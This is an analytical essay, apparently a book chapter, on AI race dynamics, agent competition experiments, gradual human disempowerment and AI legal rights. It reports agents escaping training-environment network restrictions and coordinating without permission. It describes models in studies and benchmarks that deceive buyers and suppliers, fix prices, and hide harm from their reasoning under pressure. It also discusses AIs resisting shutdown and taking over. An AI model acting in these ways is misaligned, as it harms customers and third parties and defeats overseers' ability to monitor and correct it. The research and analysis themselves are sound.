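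OpenAI paused training a second time after an agent got around the network restrictions in its training environment on 20 September. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause lasted until 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

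OpenAI decided to begin a new training run with more work on alignment instead of restarting the one that had produced the escape, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic, after incidents of its own, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused training that wasn't essential. These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a developer never gives up speed unless forced to. They also affect which AIs will exist later.

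But the pauses total less than a month, while the common pace in Gan's scenario adds more than four years. A laboratory that leads by several months can stop for two weeks and still be ahead. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because the others slow down only partly.

Statements by the companies' leaders fit the dilemma zone fairly well. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development of AI capabilities, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national safety rules. Leaders who want everyone to slow down but are afraid to do it alone would say this, but so would leaders who want credit for caution without slowing down. Rivalry between countries makes agreement harder. Condon quotes President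 Trump as saying that the United States, which he believes is well ahead of China, won't be "putting on brakes".

### Does rivalry also reward safety?

Han and colleagues' model includes the expense and delay of safety but not its commercial benefits. A company that sells AI agents has reasons to want them aligned even if it cares only about profit, since customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or breaks into other people's computers. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers like, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

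Companies also compete for staff. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names legal liability as another pressure that can stop competition from reducing safety.

These pressures work best on ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to make AI companies spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect catastrophes. It cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth 100 runs a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that would cost the world 10,000. The firm's expected loss is only 1, so paying 2 to remove the risk would not be worthwhile for the firm, even though the world's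 expected loss is 100.

Misaligned models can also slow their developers down. OpenAI lost weeks of work to its agents' escapes, so carelessness may not have been faster. Such delays could completely change the outcome of the race, but only if they cancel the whole speed advantage of unsafe work. In Han and colleagues' short race, even if unsafe work is 1.1 times as fast, unsafe developers still win every race against safe ones, and the dilemma zone runs from 9 to 70 per cent. If unsafe work is slower overall, the careful developer wins and others copy it.

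So competition should push developers to align their models when failures appear early and interrupt the work, as they did in the summer of 2026. A model that behaves well throughout training and misbehaves only after its developer has won the race does not slow that developer down.

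## What AI agents have done when made to compete

Researchers have also studied competition among AIs by setting language models against one another as shopkeepers, candidates and fishermen. The models run as agents, each with habits from its training and instructions for the task. When one cheats, the cause may be the rivalry, the instructions or the training. To judge whether rivalry was the cause, it helps to ask whether a single agent with no rivals would have done the same.

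### Training a model to please a crowd

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested Alexander's fear on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people choosing between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In the more successful of two training methods, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each version.

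The table gives the results for that method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages were "deceptive", meaning that they misrepresented the product in sales or spread disinformation in the other two contests.

| Contest | Model | Win rate | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
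|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't specify the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models had instructions to be truthful.

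The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. For sales, the paper pairs a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

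It's also unclear whether deception helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold any better, while Llama gained attention on social media with less disinformation than before. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Nobody outside the team seems to have replicated the study.

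The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only said which description made them more likely to buy. They might have judged the descriptions less favorably if they had bought a watch and its case didn't match the description.

A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in the same way. The experiment therefore shows the effects of training on an audience's approval, and competition matters only because it gives companies a stronger reason to do such training. Developers can also block it. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material, though they found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

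Instructions can have a large effect without any training. *MemeEconomy* (2026) simulated a market in which agents choose content. Telling the agents that their economic survival was at stake increased harmful choices in all ten models, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The agents made these choices from the start instead of learning them over the rounds, and ethical agents earned more. Under pressure, the models also mentioned the harm less often in their reasoning, which would make it harder for a supervisor to notice.

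### Why sellers gain when buyers lose

Sellers can also earn more by competing less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit and could see the other's past prices, but they had no other way to communicate and no instructions to collude.

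The firms sold similar but not identical products, which cost 1 per unit to make. In the simplest version, if the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

The final 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. One can use this formula to calculate what happens if the firms compete, so that neither could earn more by changing only its own price, and what happens if they charge what a monopolist owning both would.

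| | Competing | Charging the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold by both firms | 94 | 73 |
| Sellers' total profit | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Buyers' gain, after paying | 71.5 | 32.7 |

Collusion earns the sellers about 23 more and leaves the buyers about 39 worse off, so it is positive-sum among the sellers but negative-sum when buyers are included. Most of the buyers' loss goes to the sellers through higher prices. The rest comes from 21 units that are no longer sold, although buyers valued them at more than they cost to make.

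GPT-4 consistently set prices above the competitive level, though not always as high as the monopoly price. The instructions made a large difference. When they repeated that the agent should focus on profit, the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower, but still above the competitive level.

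Fish and colleagues also found part of the reason for the high prices. The agents kept notes from one round to the next, so the researchers could rewind a run and replace an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Trying to avoid price wars therefore helps keep prices up, as it does among human sellers. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

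Whether agents collude also depends on how firms use them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language-model agents that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of past results and issued a pricing plan every 25 rounds gradually lowered their prices towards the competitive level when they played each other. An inspector who checked only a firm's model and its instructions could miss this difference.

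These two studies mostly show the effects of instructions and set-up. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of competition itself, because it varied the number of sellers. Two agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five agents did not reach it within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. This supports the usual view that buyers are safer with more sellers, although superintelligences might coordinate in much larger groups.

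Conversation makes collusion easier. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, agents that could chat agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the profitable trades, although nothing in their instructions suggested doing so. Grok 4 scored high for illegality in 75 per cent of its games, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter too.

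### The vending machine cartels

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026).

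This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always buy the cheapest. If all three sellers keep the agreement, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. If one seller charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and earns $192, while the others earn nothing. Customers save only one cent a bottle unless the other sellers respond with much lower prices.

Sol came first in that round with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 averaged about $11,200 when it ran the business without rival models, which suggests that competition reduced its profits, although a single round is weak evidence.

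In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely tells a supplier that another distributor has quoted a lower price. Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A seller with no competitors would profit from the same lies, so they are better evidence of how models behave when pursuing profit than of how competition affects them.

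Hendrycks's argument holds only if agents that behave badly also win, and the results on this conflict. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and performed worse. But Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) gives an account from OpenAI's Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs' results, that GPT-5.5 won with "clean tactics" while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in the result. The models also differ in skill, so neither comparison shows how honesty affects performance. It would be fairer to test copies of one model that differ only in their scruples.

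The history of these models partly supports each side of the argument about domestication. Anthropic produced a better-behaved model that made less money in the simulation, as a breeder who cared about temperament might. But Andon Labs found that a later model, Fable 5, again used the deceptive negotiating tactics that Opus 4.8 had mostly lost. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

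### Who survives a prisoner's dilemma?

Some experiments have subjected AI agents to selection. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the table near the beginning (5, 3, 1 and 0). Two copies each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played against ten kinds of simple program, such as "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. After every player had played every other, the kinds with higher scores got more copies in the next phase. There were five phases, and the total population stayed at 24.

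The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round:

| Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

This fits the earlier calculation, in which cooperation is the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least half. With a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, always cooperating with a partner who never forgives cheating scores 4 points on average (3/0.75), while cheating from the start scores about 5.3. Gemini switched almost entirely to defection and took over two thirds of the population, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating and died out.

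The conditions of competition determined which behaviour spread in these tournaments. The models' different responses came from their training, since both received the same instructions. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, and their selection rule exaggerated small differences. Even in the tournament that eliminated it, OpenAI's model averaged 2.17 points per move, against Gemini's 2.21.

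Nicer players did better when matches were likely to continue. In another tournament, where each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, three language models played one another, a random player and a program that tried to work out its opponents' strategies. All three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of moves. The most forgiving model, Claude 3 Haiku, grew from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell from four to three.

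An earlier paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested cooperation among strangers. Twelve copies of one model played a donor game. Each began with 10 units and could give some to a partner, who received double the amount given. No pair met twice, but donors could see how generous their partners had recently been. The richest half survived into the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

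Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became cooperative in three runs out of five, while GPT-4o agents became less generous and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved only slightly. The first generation's generosity seemed to matter a great deal. Claude's first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average in the three runs that became cooperative, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. When agents could give up resources to punish one another, Claude agents became richer, but Gemini agents punished so often that they became poorer.

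Each society contained copies of only one model, so Vallinder and Hughes didn't test whether a few stingy agents of another kind could enter a society and take it over, as Hendrycks would predict.

More recent models need more help to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that they consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason first. It compares four remedies: repeating the game, publishing reputations, letting a mediator decide, and signing contracts under which players pay one another depending on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition became much less effective when players kept changing partners. The remedies worked even better under evolutionary pressure to maximise individual payoffs. This makes sense, because when a contract makes cheating unprofitable, selection favours players who don't cheat. The result also supports the hope that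 superintelligences would bargain, provided someone or something enforces their deals.

In *The Memory Curse* (2026), seven open models played four kinds of dilemma with a 99 per cent chance of another round, and could see up to 80 past rounds. Recalling more rounds made them less cooperative, although Millidge treats memory as one of the conditions for cooperation. The models may give too much weight to old defections, in which case better models might not have this problem.

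### Sharing a fishery

Agents can also compete by using up something they share, like the farmers who pollute Alexander's lake. In a 2024 simulation called GovSim, language models managed a common resource, such as a fishery, and only a few models avoided depleting it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents shared a reserve of electricity that refilled if they used it moderately. Each agent's only goal was to keep its own supply running, but together they took so much that they failed to do so.

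A superintelligence would be much less likely to misjudge how fast fish breed and empty a lake as a result, so these failures are weak evidence about stronger systems.

Letting agents make their own rules can help. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gave five agents a fishery and let them propose and vote on rules, which the software then enforced. When fish were abundant, this made the whole community 22.5 percentage points more likely to survive. When there weren't enough fish to feed all five, the advantage disappeared. No fishing rule could have saved everybody in that case, so the result doesn't show that self-government failed. It fits Alexander's view that spare resources protect cooperation, and suggests that rules are easier to set up before competition becomes desperate.

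Too much competition can also damage a market. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), firms run by language models cut prices so far that the market collapsed, and larger models weren't reliably better at avoiding this. The researchers trained a small model to act as a "stabilizing firm", which helped even its untrained competitors. But a cartel member that refuses to undercut also helps its competitors. Such restraint benefits buyers only if a price war would have ruined the sellers they depend on. Otherwise, buyers pay more.

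### How much was at stake

None of these agents had anything lasting to lose. A model whose vending business fails is still available the next day, and the "extinction" of GPT-4o mini only removed two entries from a simulation. People had trained all the models beforehand, mostly to be helpful assistants, and most of these experiments did not change them. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, selection acted only on the kinds of player present at the start. The contests can therefore show which of today's behaviors do well under certain rules, but not whether long competition would produce AIs that want to survive or grow for their own sake.

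The games were also short. No match in those tournaments lasted more than 30 rounds, and Fish and colleagues' pricing runs lasted 300. A superintelligence could plan over a much longer period. That would give it more reason to protect its reputation, but also more reason to behave well only until a betrayal became worthwhile.

Better models will probably make fewer of the mistakes that drained the electricity reserve, but they may be no less likely to fix prices, since GPT-5.2 did so in much the same way as GPT-4. Agents can also coordinate when nobody has put them in a market or a game. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of OpenAI's agents did this without permission in July 2026.

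## Whether people would share in the gains

In the pricing experiments, the simulated buyers paid too much but never ran out of money. Real buyers get most of their money by working, and superintelligences would compete with them for that work.

Even if AIs did all the labour, people could still benefit, because the AIs could be working for them, like the parent's security guard in Carlsmith's example. Carlsmith describes a common picture in which everybody has an AI assistant that earns money and fights wars on their behalf, then hands over the proceeds.

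Some people hope that customers will always want human priests and poets. Carlsmith points out that this assumes the customers are still people with money to spend. If few people can earn a wage, most will have to live on what they own or what others give them.

### Why a job may not pay enough to live on

There is a respectable economic argument that people will always find work, however good AI becomes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain it with a lawyer, Alice, who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is faster. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage because she gives up less than Alice would by doing the return.

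Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so it mainly gives up chips and electricity by doing Betty's job. If it can do an hour of her work for $1, including whatever those chips and that electricity could have earned elsewhere, nobody will pay Betty much more than $1 an hour. She can still find work at 90 cents, and both sides gain from the deal, because comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile. But it doesn't guarantee that she can live on her wages, and she can't if her food, land and energy cost $2 for every hour she works.

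The limit on Betty's wage depends on how scarce chips are. Suppose an AI could do an hour of her work in a tenth of an hour on one chip, ignoring electricity. If the best alternative use of a chip is worth $50 an hour, hiring her saves the AI $5, and she can live comfortably. If AIs build so many chips that an extra one is worth only $10 an hour, the limit falls to $1. A cleverer AI may get more out of each chip, which raises the limit, but it may also do Betty's job faster, which lowers it.

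Salib and Goldstein are hopeful because people don't need chips to survive, so an AI that was short of chips could pay people in energy or vaccines to look after its computers. But people do need energy. If an hour's work takes an AI 1 kilowatt-hour, and keeping a person fed and housed for that hour takes 2, an AI that is short of energy will do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong reason to let people "starve in the dark", but they suggest that powerful AIs might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. However, AIs that can build reactors can probably build chip factories too, which would push wages back down.

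Wages may rise for a long time before they fall. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy approaching full automation, and finds that total labour income becomes proportional to a measure of the useful work left for people, multiplied by how productive their surroundings are. The measure of useful work shrinks as AI takes over tasks, but grows if AI makes people better at the remaining ones. If it falls from 10 to 1 while the productivity of their surroundings grows twentyfold, labour income doubles. If it then falls to 0.01 while that productivity only doubles, labour income drops by 98 per cent.

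Cheap AI labour would also make many goods cheaper, so $1 might buy a great deal of medical advice or entertainment. It would buy much less land or energy if AIs competed with people for them.

### Living on capital

People who own shares in the companies that replace workers can gain from the same change that lowers wages. If Betty works 2,000 hours a year at about $1 an hour, she earns about $2,000, which is half her living costs of $4,000. With $40,000 invested at 5 per cent, she can cover the difference, and with $80,000 she doesn't need to work.

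People who own nothing would not benefit from this unless governments taxed the owners or gave everyone a share. Even owners could fall behind. If AIs bid up the price of land and energy until Betty's living costs reached $8,000 a year, she would need $120,000 invested, unless she owned land. She would also have to spend some of her income to stay alive, while an AI could reinvest nearly all of its income. People could become much richer and still own a shrinking share of the world, like the group that spends 1 per cent a year on what it values.

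A small share of an enormous economy might be plenty. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1 per cent of it would be as large as the whole economy is now. Whether people could keep even that share depends on whoever enforces property rights, currently governments.

### Needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the less obvious reason that none of these systems could function without people.

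Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending is roughly 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, which they earn because companies need their labour. A company that replaces its workers with AI avoids minimum wages and social security contributions, and a company that insists on human supervision of its AIs may lose to one that doesn't. Expecting automation also speeds it up, since few people will spend years learning a job they expect an AI to take.

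States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated police would not have that reason to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

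*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use soon, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens need. It overstates the danger by saying that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run, which illustrates the danger better. Norway became a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the order of events may matter, which supports acting early. But a tax on AI would also give governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens, so it could weaken their reason to care what citizens need, which is the problem the tax is meant to prevent.

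Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their society failed, but AIs could sustain one without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a minor example of a pattern that AIs help to preserve. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

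In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well but decide less and less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make more elaborate traditional art and reach larger audiences than before, but have little influence in the countries where they live. In the harsher outcome, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even basic necessities. People might not expect this, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

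### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers it a serious weakness that this scenario involves so little resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse but hardly any that would slow it down. But people act on what they expect. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless might revolt long before it could, and their revolt could stop the process or send it in a completely different direction.

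Jedlička is probably right that the path won't be smooth. But resistance works best while people are still needed, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer who can do without the strikers. Frightened governments might also respond to unrest by automating their police sooner.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with such problems as they arise. It guesses that the danger is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also disputes that handing decisions to AIs would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AIs that shared people's goals might give them more control over events, as a good doctor gives a patient more control over an illness.

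Waiting could be risky if people lose the ability to take back decisions they have handed to AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises an argument by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) that people will delegate to AI because they are slower than it, lose their skills through lack of practice, and then find it increasingly hard to resist. The same essay argues that Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate how well institutions serve people now. If that's true, people have less to lose than the theory suggests, but they also start with weaker defences.

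Another common answer is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AIs, gives this answer to the worry that such corporations would come to control much of the economy. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* calls this sort of reply a shell game. We could reasonably expect the state to correct the economy, or culture to correct the state, if only one of these systems were losing its need for people, but all three are losing it at the same time. Citizens who live on payments from the state, for example, depend on a government that no longer needs them.

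Still, governments can respond to people whose work they don't depend on. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend enormous sums on them because they vote. Their votes count because officials and soldiers accept election results. If AIs replaced those officials and soldiers, voters' influence would depend heavily on whether the AIs accepted the results too.

Giving everyone a loyal AI assistant might not be enough either. In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says that even perfectly loyal assistants might fail to solve collective problems. The co-author thinks it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Very skilled AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might hurry to be the first to make threats they couldn't take back.

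### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein think people would be safer if AIs had legal rights. Their argument begins with an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent. The owner would prefer an AI with 80 per cent overlap, and so has a reason to switch off or retrain the first one. That AI has a reason to resist, and the law gives it no protection.

Their model treats people and AIs as two players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs multiplied by 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The threat of punishment doesn't change this, because the AIs already expect people to destroy them.

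A right not to be deleted would help only in some cases, because it makes AIs better off at people's expense. Suppose AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to rebelling, and people need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone. If people get 5,000 by exploiting AIs that don't fight back, they could give up 1,500 of it and both conditions would be met. But if they get only 3,999, no concession could meet both.

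Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations do. A court couldn't enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, since it might not exist after the promise was broken. It could enforce a contract in which an AI designed a vaccine in return for computing time. Each such trade earns each side 3 in the model, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. With the AIs' payoff first, the choice becomes:

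| | People keep trading | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs keep trading** | over 5,000, over 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Trading is now the best choice for a side that expects the other to trade. A side that expects an attack should still attack first, so the law also has to give both sides reason to expect peace to last. Salib and Goldstein cite some encouraging evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace.

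The model ignores the possibility that trade will end or that the players care less about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades are required. But if there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that it was the last, trading is worth only 3,000 on average (3/0.001), however patient the two sides are. Trading beats a successful attack only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent. A chance that low might be easy to achieve with billions of trades a year, but it would be much harder if people had only a few things worth buying.

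### When people have nothing to offer

The amount an AI gains from each trade matters even more. If it gained 0.003 instead of 3, it would need about 1.7 million trades to make up for not attacking, and if it gained nothing, no number of trades would be enough.

Betty's job shows how this could happen while she still had a comparative advantage. If an AI pays her 90 cents an hour for work it could do itself for $1, it gains 10 cents an hour by employing her. If it took the land and energy that keep her alive, it would gain $2 an hour. Leaving her resources alone therefore costs the AI $1.90 an hour, and it will do so only if taking them would cost more than that or if it has some other reason not to take them.

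Salib and Goldstein accept that the scheme fails once trade with people is worthless to AIs, and say that private law rights would then "generate no human safety". They expect this to require an extraordinarily powerful AI, one that could win a war with almost no losses or that had nearly unlimited resources. In a footnote, they suggest that people might make war less attractive by arranging for valuable resources to be destroyed automatically if AIs took over. An AI would need to be very powerful to overcome such a defense. But it wouldn't need unlimited resources to lose interest in trade, because a shortage of energy would make Betty's share worth taking.

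Rights could also speed up the change they are meant to make safe, because an AI that can own property can save up for weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would take away the rights of AIs that used their wealth to become more dangerous, and wouldn't give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their affairs private. They argue that punishment would work better on AIs that owned property, because those AIs would have something to lose. That seems right for AIs of roughly human ability, but a fine would deter a superintelligence only if somebody was strong enough to collect it.

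### Whose property would AIs respect?

Superintelligences that bargained with one another instead of fighting would probably need some system of property. Would they have any reason to include people in it?

One reason AIs might leave people's property alone is that taking it can set a precedent. Suppose people own 1 unit of a world worth 1,000 and AIs own the other 999. If taking that unit raised the AIs' chance of later losing everything to stronger AIs by just over 0.1 percentage points, they would lose more than they gained on average. The less people owned, the less AIs would gain by taking it. AIs that expected to become weak or outdated might particularly want a rule that protected owners who could no longer defend themselves, just as workers have a reason to want secure pensions.

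The precedent matters only if AIs see people as in the same position as themselves. A rule that protects only AIs might be just as easy to follow. Human societies have often protected the property of some groups while taking property from others.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans to the prisoners, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants. This supports the idea that robbing one group can frighten others, at least when the others have money tied up with the victims. AIs that had lent to people or invested in their companies would have a similar reason to object. But the Inquisition continued, because it benefited from the seizures while the whole country bore much of the cost.

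Many people who worry about AI think it is naive to rely on property rights at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a legal claim to own a superintelligence would have almost no effect on it. Oliver Habryka adds that property ownership hasn't reliably survived changes of this size in the past. Mowshowitz points out that the essay he is discussing assumes property will be secure while also calling for heavy taxes on wealth. Taxation isn't confiscation, but people who expect governments to change the rules for a good cause should also expect AIs with political influence to change them.

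David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a less sweeping argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. A small group of "legacy humans" might nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's while producing nothing and making none of the decisions. He compares them to kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads with a very small share of the surplus. He doesn't think this outcome is certain, partly because keeping people alive would cost so little. A figurehead king can live very well, but only because the people who hold the real power have some attachment to him or to the law.

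People could also lose their property without theft. They might sell their land to pay for food, or agree to contracts that no human can understand. An AI adviser could warn them if it were as capable as the AI on the other side of the deal and were trying to serve its client's interests.

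## Whether competition can be limited without a single ruler

Property rights and other limits on competition could protect people, but only if somebody enforces them. A singleton could enforce any limit it chose because nobody could defy it. Nobody could correct it either, so many people would prefer limits that several powers could maintain together.

### The case for a benevolent ruler

Alexander's remedy for Moloch is a second god, Elua, who stands for art, love and other fragile things. "Only another god can kill Moloch," Alexander writes. Hanson, who quotes the passage on Overcoming Bias, takes it to mean that people should build a small AI with good values and let it grow suddenly until it rules the galaxy.

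A single ruler could deal with both problems Carlsmith distinguishes. It could make every fish farmer use a filter, though the farmers might have agreed to that themselves. It could also distribute food so that rats gained nothing by giving up art, which no voluntary agreement would achieve.

Hanson sees enormous risks in making one AI grow that fast and in relying on its original design to control it afterwards. Even if that went well, Hanson fears that a single system would decay, destroy itself or stop people from settling distant places where it couldn't easily control them. Hanson argues that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable cure for decay. The worry applies even without AI, since governments have been growing in scale for centuries and a worldwide elite already shares many norms.

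How much protection rivals provide depends on whether disasters stay local. Suppose there are ten independent powers, each with a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself in a given century. If each disaster stays local, the chance that no power survives the century is about one in ten trillion, compared with 5 per cent for a singleton with the same failings. But if any one power's disaster would kill everybody, as an engineered plague might, the chance of ruin with ten powers is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Hanson's argument is therefore strong for ordinary decline but weak for weapons that one careless power could use to destroy the rest.

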